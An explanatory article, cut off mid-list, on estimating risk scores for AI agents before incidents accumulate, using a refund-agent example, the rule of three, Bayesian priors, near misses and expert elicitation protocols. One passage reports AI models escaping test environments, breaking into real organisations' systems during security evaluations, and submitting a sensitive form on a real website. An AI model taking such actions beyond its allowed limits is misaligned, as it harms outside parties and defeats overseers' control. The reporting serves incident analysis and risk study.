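# Risk scores built from expert judgement before incident data exist

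## What a risk score claims, and what it lacks without incidents

A risk score is a number or grade that summarises how much harm to expect from a system, used to compare systems or decide what to do about one. Insurers use risk scores to set premiums, and security teams use them to choose which software flaws to fix first. Analysts can derive a score for an old technology from records of past harm, but a new technology has few or no such records, so they have to rely on expert judgement, comparable cases and any usage logs.

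AI agents are in that position now. An agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that most of the risk from agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability insurance whose premiums don't account for it. Regulators also want risk to be quantified. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the state of the art is.

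Suppose a retailer lets its AI customer-service agent issue refunds. The company wants a risk score for the agent before sending it more customers. It decides in advance that the only harm it will count as an incident is an unauthorised payment, meaning a refund that the company's rules did not allow.

Even that definition leaves some cases unclear. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records a car dealer's chatbot that offered a customer a wrong price, which the dealer then honoured. The entry's AI-written explanation still classes this as an incident, on the ground that the error had already harmed the customer. If the retailer's agent promises a refund outside the rules and a manager lets it stand, the company could count it as an unauthorised payment or not. Either choice works if the company makes it before the first case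 comes in.

Other definitions of an incident would give a very different count. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event", so a wrongful refund that a clerk stopped in time could count. The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, limit "serious incident" to outcomes such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so a wrongful $60 refund would not count.

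### Severity, likelihood and risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, but the usual method is to multiply them.

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two agents. Agent A makes an unauthorised payment of $40 in one conversation out of 1,000. Agent B makes one of $40,000 in one conversation out of a million. Each agent costs an average of four cents a conversation. At 100,000 conversations a month, A loses about $4,000 every month, which the company can budget for as it does for shoplifting. B loses nothing in roughly nine months out of ten, and then loses $40,000 at once.

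Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to multiplying probability by consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a list of triplets, each holding a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Sorting the list by size of loss and adding up the probabilities from the largest loss downwards gives a curve that shows the probability of losing at least any given amount. Agent A is a thousand times more likely than agent B to lose $40 or more, but only B can lose $1,000 or more. Because the curves cross, which agent is riskier depends on which losses the company minds. Kaplan and Garrick allowed that an analyst can reduce a curve to a single number, but only with "a great loss of information".

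Suppose the company announces that its agent scored 7 out of 10. If the scale tracks severity, B should score above A. If it tracks likelihood, A should score far above B, and if it tracks average loss, they tie. Readers can't tell from the number alone which of these the scale tracks. This confusion is common with CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 score for software vulnerabilities, which measures only severity. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A high score can also reflect missing information. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, the database's staff assume the worst case and enter 10.0, the same score they would give a flaw thoroughly documented to be that severe.

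People also mistake other labels for risk scores. In *Risk levels*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists customer-service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks. This classification is based on type of use, so a chatbot that can pay out money appears to fall in the same class as one that only gives opening hours. Developers also publish scores on capability tests. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model. It is not expressed in units of harm or likelihood, so a decision-maker cannot weigh it against anything.

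### The basic terms

Six terms recur in everything that follows.

| Term | Meaning | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The amount of use in which an incident could have happened | 50,000 conversations in which the agent had the power to pay |
| Base rate | Incidents per unit of exposure in a defined population | 5 unauthorised payments in those 50,000 conversations, or 1 in 10,000 |
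| Prior | A probability distribution for an unknown rate, which someone states before using the data at hand | Before launch, a fraud specialist is 90% sure that the rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Ordinal scale | A scale whose values give an order but whose gaps have no fixed size | A "high" agent is worse than a "medium" one, by an unknown amount |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 200 agents with a forecast of 10%, about 20 have an incident |
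| Discrimination | How well a score ranks cases that end in harm above cases that do not | Agents that later made unauthorised payments had mostly scored higher than those that made none |

Exposure can be counted in more than one way. If only 4,000 of the 50,000 conversations reached the point where the agent considered a refund, the same five incidents give a rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 10,000. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of more than twelve. The choice of population matters just as much. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the historical frequency of a harm without AI and then estimates what the AI adds. For the retailer, that would mean starting from the wrongful refunds that human clerks already make.

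A prior differs from a base rate in that it describes somebody's knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give probability a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less, and you can apply the same measure to a horse race or to an agent that has not launched. They argue that without enough data there is "nothing else one can do but use probability", in reply to the many people they had heard call it useless in that situation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) takes the same position on AI systems, and discusses intervals for cases where a single probability would look too precise. Once data come in, the analyst updates the prior, and the updated distribution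 is called the posterior.

A risk score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. If one agent in a hundred has an incident each year, a score that gives every agent a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A score that ranks the agents correctly but makes every probability ten times too high discriminates perfectly, yet an insurer that used it to set premiums would greatly overcharge its customers. An ordinal scale can be tested only for discrimination until someone attaches probabilities to its scores, because a score of 7 doesn't specify how often incidents should occur.

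### Three situations that people call "no data"

The retailer opens its incident log and finds it blank. That can come about in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

If the agent has not launched yet, exposure is zero and the empty log gives no information about the rate. Specialists' estimates, the record of similar systems, and tests before launch can help. The retailer can stage 2,000 conversations, some with customers who lie, and count the wrongful refunds. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers treat such evaluation results as "quasi-actuarial data", though staged customers will try only the tricks that their scriptwriters think of. Loss records from other fields are a safer guide to the severity of failures than to their likelihood. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds no systematic history of insurance claims for agents, and uses records of cyber losses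 as "anchors" for the kinds of cost that follow a failure and their rough size. The paper does not estimate frequencies from these records, which seems right, since a database of breaches at companies without agents cannot show how often an agent will fail. The lack of data also returns whenever the company replaces the model inside the agent, because past exposure may be a poor guide to the new version. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and expect loss data to lag behind.

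Or the agent may have handled many conversations without a recorded incident. This is stronger evidence the more exposure there has been, so a clean record over 300,000 refund requests rules out lower incident rates than a clean record over 300 does. Kaplan and Garrick apply this reasoning to accident scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. By definition, these have occurred zero times in all the years of experience so far, and that zero goes into the calculation like any other count. It helps to have a reliable log of exposure and a log of near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm. If the retailer's agent tried to make 40 wrongful refunds in 100,000 conversations and a spending limit blocked all 40, the incident log would be blank even though the agent fails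 four times in 10,000 conversations. The clean record would be due to the spending limit, so a manager who raised the limit because of that record would soon have incidents.

The worst case is a log that is blank because nobody noticed or counted the incidents that happened. Payments are prone to this. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this difficulty from a banking conference. The retailer's ledger has the same gap if it lists refunds without the reason for each.

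Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, the AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of security tests on its Claude models. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic, its testing partner, nor the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. Before the review, the record wrongly showed no incidents in 141,006 runs. After it, the rate was about one run in 23,500. That rate does not carry over to ordinary use, because it depended on one faulty set-up and on models running without their usual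 safeguards.

A later scan of 481 million transcripts raised the number of models involved from three to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases of other kinds, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

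The retailer can find uncounted incidents only through an audit, by checking a random sample of past refunds against the rules. More months of clean records will not help, and neither will a correction factor. If the company believes that it catches half of all incidents, it can double its count, but doubling zero still gives zero. Public databases are no substitute, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor gather their cases from news articles, which do not cover a $60 refund. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that reliance on media coverage misses unreported incidents and overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, so the evidence the retailer needs is mostly in its own files.

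### Agreement with experts and agreement with the world

Suppose the retailer builds a score from five fraud specialists' estimates. It can check whether the score matches what the specialists think. It can also check whether unauthorised payments occur about as often as the score implies, and mostly among the agents that scored high. People tend to confuse these two checks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a check on expert opinion. A cybersecurity expert was asked to estimate and review twelve probabilities, three of which had planted false figures with false reasons attached. He objected to all three. This result is useful because a reviewer who accepts planted numbers adds nothing. But the test covered only one expert and three false figures, and an expert with firm but mistaken views on all twelve would have passed just as easily, because the test measures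 only how far a figure is from the expert's own opinion.

A risk score that faithfully encodes expert judgement also inherits any errors in that judgement. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said no. A panel of his neighbours would presumably have agreed, and a score that captured their view precisely would have been just as wrong. Insurers may be making a milder version of this mistake about AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys put different questions to different people, so the gap proves little by itself.

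A crude score that drops half of what the specialists said may predict better than they do if that half was noise, but only outcomes can show whether it does. The retailer can check the score against expert opinion in an afternoon, before the agent has served anyone, and "validated by experts" refers only to this check. Checking the score against outcomes requires exposure and a working count of incidents, and for rare payments it may take years.

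Building and revising such a score follows a fairly fixed order. The builder defines the incident, the unit of exposure and what the number will mean, then works out what the existing record can show, even if it contains no incidents. Specialists give probabilities, and the builder tests and corrects their confidence. The builder then turns the estimates into points. The designers of CVSS faced this problem, as did the software security foundation OWASP with AIVSS, its score for AI agents. The company then has to act on a score that nobody has validated. Meanwhile, it counts incidents carefully enough to correct the score. It combines the first few with the experts' prior and, once there are many outcomes, replaces the experts' weights, as the developers of some medical scores have done.

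## What a record of no incidents can show

Suppose the retailer's agent has handled 30,000 conversations in which it had the power to pay, and the log contains no unauthorised payments. If each conversation counts as one run, the observed rate is zero. The true rate could still be above zero, just as a coin that lands heads three times in a row can still land tails. But the company can work out which true rates would make a record of no incidents unlikely.

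If each run independently has probability p of an incident, the probability of no incidents in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−np), so it depends only on np, the expected number of incidents.

| True rate | Expected incidents in 30,000 runs | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 | 37% |
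| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 97% |

Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for 30,000 runs it gives 1 in 10,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 60 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

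The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs and one that fails once in a million would both probably have no incidents after 30,000 runs, so a clean record of that length can hardly distinguish them. The bound also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 10,000, because that claim requires a prior. The 5% is a convention, and using 1% instead raises the bound to 4.6/n, or about 1 in 6,500.

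### What the rule of three takes for granted

The calculation treats the runs as independent. If the 30,000 runs were 300 scripted conversations replayed 100 times each, the agent would mostly have repeated itself, and the company would have something closer to 300 trials and a bound of 1 in 100. Real customers are more varied, but they copy each other. Once somebody posts a phrase that persuades the agent to give a refund, dozens of incidents can occur in an afternoon, with no earlier sign of them in the log.

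The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same. If the company replaced the underlying model after 20,000 runs, only the last 10,000 are evidence about the current agent, and the bound rises to about 1 in 3,300. A higher spending limit or a new group of customers creates the same problem.

Finally, the bound holds only if the company notices every incident. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000, and if it notices none, the record gives no bound.

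Even when all this holds, analysts can overstate the total risk by adding bounds together. Suppose the retailer tracks ten kinds of harm and has seen none. Each has a bound of 1 in 10,000, and the ten add up to 1 in 1,000. But the log contains no incident of any kind in 30,000 runs, so the bound for all ten together is still 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper from the University of Strathclyde, warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism, and proposes a point estimate instead.

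### A prior as imagined experience

The company usually knows something about the incident rate before the first run. The standard way to include that knowledge is to use a gamma distribution as the prior for the unknown rate. This is equivalent to having already seen *a* incidents in *b* runs, and its mean is *a*/*b*. To update it, the analyst adds the real incidents to *a* and the real runs to *b*.

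This works because the gamma curve for a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and the chance of n clean runs is e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+n)λ), which is another gamma curve with b + n in place of b.

Suppose the fraud specialists expect one incident per 5,000 runs, about as confidently as if they had watched 5,000 runs and seen one. After 30,000 runs without an incident, the posterior mean is one incident per 35,000 runs. That is a seventh of the rate the specialists expected, but the posterior distribution still implies a 46% chance of at least one incident in the next 30,000 runs.

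Specialists don't normally think in imagined runs, but an analyst can convert their ranges into them. Before launch, the fraud specialist was 90% sure that the rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which is equivalent to a prior of roughly 0.84 incidents in 2,700 imagined runs. Combining that prior with the incident-free record gives a posterior mean of about 1 in 39,000.

Some analysts prefer a prior that contains no expert opinion. One is the uniform prior, which gives every rate equal weight and amounts to one imagined incident in no runs. Its posterior mean here is 1 in 30,000. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed another so that the answer would not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate or, say, its logarithm. For an incident rate, the Jeffreys prior amounts to half an incident in no runs, so the posterior mean is 0.5/30,000, or 1 in 60,000. Although both priors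 are meant to be neutral, their posterior means differ by a factor of two. With 30 incidents in the log, they would differ by less than 2%.

| Prior | Imagined incidents | Imagined runs | Posterior mean after 30,000 clean runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 15,600 |
| Specialists, 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 11,700 |
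| Same rate, ten times the weight | 10 | 50,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Same rate, a tenth of the weight | 0.1 | 500 | 1 in 305,000 | 1 in 53,000 |

The last three priors all have a mean of 1 in 5,000, but their posterior means differ by a factor of 38. The weakest of the three, worth a tenth of an incident, gives the lowest. It puts most of its weight on very low rates and a little on very high ones, and those high rates account for almost all of its mean. A record of no incidents rules them out, so the mean falls sharply.

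*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example of this effect. A contrast agent, a drug that radiologists give patients before a scan, was known to cause a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new agent had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk, which seems much too pessimistic for a similar drug. The paper therefore uses a prior with the old agent's risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to seeing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, and the posterior mean is 0.022%.

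That is about a seventh of the old risk, based on 167 patients. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, a clean record that short would occur 78% of the time, so such a large improvement is hard to believe. The problem is the fitted curve, which puts half its weight on risks below one in several hundred million. No radiologist is likely to believe that. An analyst who also asked for a median, or for a low figure that the risk probably exceeds, would notice the problem.

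Winkler and colleagues are more convincing when they argue against choosing pessimistic numbers to be safe. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Doctors who used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate would have put the chance that she had the disorder at under 2%. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on medical advice gave about 5%, so the pessimistic false-positive rate understated the baby's risk. Similarly, if the retailer assumes the worst about how often its fraud alarm goes off by mistake, it will dismiss suspicious refunds that it should investigate.

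### The actuary and the airliners

The best-known case of pricing an event with no record comes from the 1950s. The chief executive of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, L. H. Longley-Cook, how likely it was that two passenger planes would collide in mid-air. According to Goldman's *Bayes’ Gift*, no such collision had ever happened. On 6 January 1955 Longley-Cook replied that, other conditions remaining equal, the company could expect "anything from 0 to 4" in the next ten years, and advised that reinsurance seemed essential.

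The forecast did well. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. On 16 December 1960, two more collided over New York, killing 134. The next fatal collision between two American airliners came in December 1965, after the ten-year forecast period had ended.

The premise that there had been no earlier collisions holds only for fatal collisions between two passenger flights. The *CAB Midair Collisions Report* (1961), from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated American air accidents, lists three earlier collisions between two airline aircraft. The first was at Aberdeen, Maryland, in 1946. In 1951, two planes on training flights collided at Oakland, killing three people. In 1953, scheduled United and American passenger flights collided at Michigan City, Indiana, and nobody died. *Actuaries as Heroes* (Jaffe, 2013) gives the forecast's wording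 as "air carrier-to-air carrier collisions", which covers all three.

Even official histories are imprecise about this. According to *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the Grand Canyon accident, none of the 80 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955 involved two large air transports. But the Oakland planes were both four-engined DC-4s.

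Three collisions occurred in the 17 years from 1938 to 1954, or about 1.8 a decade. At that rate, about 97% of decades would have between zero and four collisions. So someone could have produced Longley-Cook's forecast from the accident files alone, without a prior. Goldman reports that Longley-Cook used data on airline accidents in general, which may have included these three.

Nobody seems to have preserved his calculation. Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, reconstructs it by starting from a uniform prior on the chance of a collision in any year and adding five years without one. The chance for the next year is then 1 in 7, with an upper limit of 39%, or about four collisions in ten years. This matches the forecast, but the match looks like luck, because counting the same five years as 60 months, with a uniform prior on the monthly chance, would have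 given an upper limit of nearly six. The reconstruction also assumes five years without a collision, but the five years before the forecast included both Oakland and Michigan City.

Other conditions also changed. American air travel grew by 15% a year in the 1950s, according to *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*, the FAA's account of the New York accident. At that pace traffic quadruples in a decade, and the number of pairs of planes that could meet grows about sixteenfold. Over the same period, the government was overhauling air traffic control. Two collisions are compatible with an underlying average of one per decade or of five, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether the method was sound. The main strength of the advice to reinsure is probably that it was good across that whole range.

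### Borrowing from comparable cases

Longley-Cook could have used data on other collisions, but then the answer would have depended on which ones. By the end of 1954, the Civil Aeronautics Board had counted 303 mid-air collisions of civil aircraft since 1938. Nineteen involved an airline plane, and three involved two airline planes. Those counts give rates of 178, 11 and 1.8 collisions per decade.

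The largest class of collisions provides the most data but is the least relevant. Most collisions between private aircraft happened in daylight and good visibility, near an airport, as the planes prepared to land. The Grand Canyon collision happened at 21,000 feet, between flights that had left the controlled airways for more direct routes. Better habits around small airfields would have greatly reduced the total number of collisions without making the Grand Canyon collision any less likely.

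Estimates of likelihood and severity may need different reference classes. Barnett (1999), in *Runway Collisions*, accepts that forecasts of how often planes will collide on American runways should use American records, but argues for using worldwide data to estimate how many people die when they do. At the time, the only fatal American collision between two jets since 1970, in Detroit, had killed 4% of those on board, while the collisions in Tenerife and Madrid had killed 88% and 69%. Local rules and traffic largely determine how often planes collide on a runway, but a full jet is no less vulnerable in the United States than elsewhere.

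For the retailer, the obvious comparison is its human clerks. Suppose they made 100 wrongful refunds in 200,000 cases, or 1 in 2,000. If the company uses that whole record as its prior, the agent's 30,000 clean runs barely change the estimate, and the posterior mean is 100/230,000, or 1 in 2,300. Yet an agent with the clerks' error rate would be expected to produce 15 incidents in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 10 million. The agent's rate is plainly lower than the clerks', but a prior with that much weight keeps the estimate close to theirs.

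The company can keep the clerks' rate and give it less weight, for example by treating it as one incident in 2,000 runs. The posterior mean then drops to 1 in 32,000. The company has to judge how much to discount the comparison, because a log with no incidents can't determine it. The discount should be large because clerks and agents fail differently. A clerk who falls for a trick usually learns from it, while the same trick may keep working on the agent until somebody changes the agent.

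### Near misses

Near misses, which safety engineers call accident precursors, are more common than accidents, so they are easier to count. Time magazine reported a Civil Aeronautics Board study that found 452 near misses between planes in the last four months of 1956, with Los Angeles at the top of the list. An analyst who knew what share of near misses end in a collision could multiply that share by the number of near misses to estimate how many collisions to expect.

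Goldman's *Bayes' Gift* describes a case with far higher stakes. In the 1950s Albert Madansky, a statistician at the research organisation RAND, had to estimate the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion, which had never happened. He found a list of serious accidents with unarmed nuclear weapons and reasoned from the number of opportunities for an explosion. If each opportunity has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an explosion, 10,000 of them carry a total risk of about 1%. The number of opportunities came from the accidents, but the one-in-a-million chance was an assumption. In 1958 Madansky and his colleague Fred Iklé persuaded the general in charge of the bombers to adopt new precautions.

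The same gap appears with the retailer's spending limit. In the earlier case, the agent attempted 40 wrongful refunds in 100,000 conversations and the limit blocked every one. With no failures in 40 attempts, the rule of three implies that the limit could still fail up to 3/40 of the time. Multiplying that by 40 attempts per 100,000 conversations gives a bound of 3 wrongful refunds per 100,000 conversations. The company would get the same bound from 100,000 conversations with no incidents, without counting any near misses.

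Near misses improve the bound only if the company has separate evidence about the barrier that stopped them. For example, it could test the spending limit with 10,000 wrongful refunds. If the limit blocked them all, its failure rate would be below about 3 in 10,000, and the combined figure would fall to roughly 1 in 8 million. Airspace planners have used a similar approach since the 1960s. *Thirty Years of Modeling Midair Collisions* recounts how they began to model the steps that lead to a collision to set safe distances between planes over the North Atlantic.

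The figure of 1 in 8 million is much less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the limit working equally well against every attempt. A customer who has talked the agent into one forbidden refund may also talk it into splitting the payment into sums too small for the limit to catch. The agent and the limit then fail together, and multiplying their failure rates badly understates the risk.

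Counts of near misses also depend on who reports them and what qualifies. The US government's table of the *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions* grades reports by how close the planes came and whether they would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. It includes some in which a collision was unlikely whatever the pilots did. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so a campaign to encourage reporting can raise the count even as flying gets safer. If the retailer began to log every refund that the agent considered and then dropped, its count would also rise, even if the agent were getting safer.

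### One in a million

To claim that its agent makes fewer than one unauthorised payment per million runs, the retailer would need 3 million clean runs under the rule of three, a hundred times what it has. That would take more than eight years at 1,000 runs a day. One incident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

To have a good chance of passing, the agent also needs a true incident rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million runs without an incident. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%.

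A looser standard of proof requires fewer clean runs. With the Jeffreys prior, 1.9 million are enough for a 95% bound of one in a million, and the posterior mean reaches that rate after only 500,000. A company that publishes the figure should therefore say whether it is a mean or a bound, and which prior it used. The specialists' prior of one incident in 5,000 runs makes almost no difference at this scale. A prior strong enough to matter, such as one incident in a million imagined runs, would already include the claim the company is trying to prove.

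Retailers can build a long record faster by pooling their runs. A hundred retailers with 30,000 clean runs each have 3 million between them. The runs can be combined only if all the retailers use the same agent with the same powers and check their refunds. Otherwise the pool mixes different incident rates, and its average can hide one retailer with a badly configured agent.

Eight years is also far longer than any version of the agent is likely to last. If the retailer changes the model every six months, each version completes about 180,000 runs, which supports a bound of 1 in 60,000 at best. Any stronger claim about the current version has to rest partly on tests, comparable systems or expert judgement.

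## Getting probabilities from experts

Experts usually give their judgement in phrases such as "fairly safe", which an analyst can't put into a prior or compare with an incident count. An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts instead. It should also keep the most senior or talkative person from deciding the answer for the whole group.

Suppose the retailer is about to launch a new version of its refund agent and wants an estimate from five experts. It needs a question whose answer can be checked later, unlike "How risky is the new version?" It could ask how many unauthorised payments an audit will find in the agent's first 100,000 conversations with the power to pay, if the current spending limit stays in place. If the question left out the limit, one expert might assume that it stays and another that it goes. Their estimates would then differ even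 if they agreed about how the agent would behave with or without the limit.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes diverse groups of experts as the usual best practice, because their members bring different perspectives and can cross-examine each other's reasoning. Five people from one fraud team would have much the same experience, so the retailer might choose two of them and add an engineer who knows the agent, a clerk who handles disputed refunds and an outsider who tests such systems professionally.

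All five should start from the same evidence. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, whose advice Healthcare Economist summarises, recommends that analysts compile it in a single dossier. Here the dossier would contain the old version's 30,000 clean runs, the clerks' rate of 1 in 2,000 and the results of staged conversations.

Each expert then answers alone. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a protocol in which a full answer includes a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies in that range. For example, an expert might say that the count will be between 2 and 60, with a best guess of 10, and that she is 80% sure of the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

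The experts then compare and discuss their answers. They don't have to agree. The discussion lets them share evidence and notice if they read the question differently. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate in private.

Finally, the analyst combines the second estimates. Suppose the five best guesses are 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 unauthorised payments. Their average is about 27, and nearly three quarters of that comes from one expert. Their geometric mean, which treats a guess ten times too high like one ten times too low, is 10. The retailer should choose between these rules before it sees the estimates, so that it can't pick the one that gives the more convenient answer. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for trials of rare-disease treatments, similarly advises researchers to plan in advance what they will do if the trial data contradict the experts' prior.

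### What the protocols do with disagreement

IDEA is one of several protocols. They differ mainly in what experts learn from each other and in who produces the final figure.

| Protocol | Discussion | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Over several rounds, experts see anonymous summaries of each other's answers and reasons | The analyst pools the last round of answers |
| IDEA | Experts talk to each other between two private estimates | The analyst pools the second estimates, usually with equal weights |
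| SHELF | A facilitator leads a discussion after private estimates | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Experts usually answer separately | The analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers |

Anonymity keeps Delphi panelists from deferring to famous members, but clearing up misunderstandings through written comments is slow. IDEA lets experts talk to each other while keeping their estimates private. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to rank emerging issues and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

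SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, goes furthest in seeking agreement among experts. In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan describes this as behavioural aggregation, in which the experts combine their judgements through discussion. They don't have to share one belief, but they must agree on what an impartial observer would reasonably believe after hearing them all. The group can give reasons for its result, though a forceful member can still pull it towards their own view. Cooke's method avoids that problem, but the analyst needs questions that are close to the subject and whose answers the experts don't know. For the refund agent, these could be questions about fraud rates in the company's own files.

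No protocol has become the standard. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, the European Food Safety Authority's guideline covers Cooke's model (also called the Classical Method), SHELF and the authority's own version of Delphi. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares Cooke's model, SHELF and equal weighting of experts in one clinical trial.

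### From benchmark results to probabilities

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to study how much AI helps cyber criminals, a question on which there is almost no direct data. It asked experts what a model's score on a benchmark (a capability test) implies for real attacks.

The work began with a pilot on a single step of an attack, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told experts that a criminal group working without AI had a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying malicious software. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance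 of success if it had a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

The workshop lasted two hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. SaferAI invited twenty people and eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't come and two left after an hour. SaferAI also discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, which left five estimates for each of the harder tasks.

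According to the published summary, the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. However, the experts worked in two separate groups, and the individual estimates in the paper's appendix suggest a different conclusion.

| Fastest human time for the task | Group A, average final estimate | Group B, average final estimate |
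|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the five final estimates were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None of them falls in the range of 40% to 65%, which describes the average of two groups of experts who disagreed.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles have little to do with the messy work of a real operation. Discussion within the groups widened this split. On the fourth task, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, mainly because one member of group A moved from 40% to 55%. Someone who had watched only group A would have seen three experts converge and might have taken that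 as evidence. With so few people, assigning them to groups differently could have changed the result.

In the discussions, experts also asked about details missing from the question: what defences the victim had, how long the criminals could take, and whether the model could solve a task once or every time. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

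### Six steps and nine models

SaferAI's later work embeds such questions in a full estimate of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lays out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's example categories gave 560 combinations, and it modelled nine scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage if it does.
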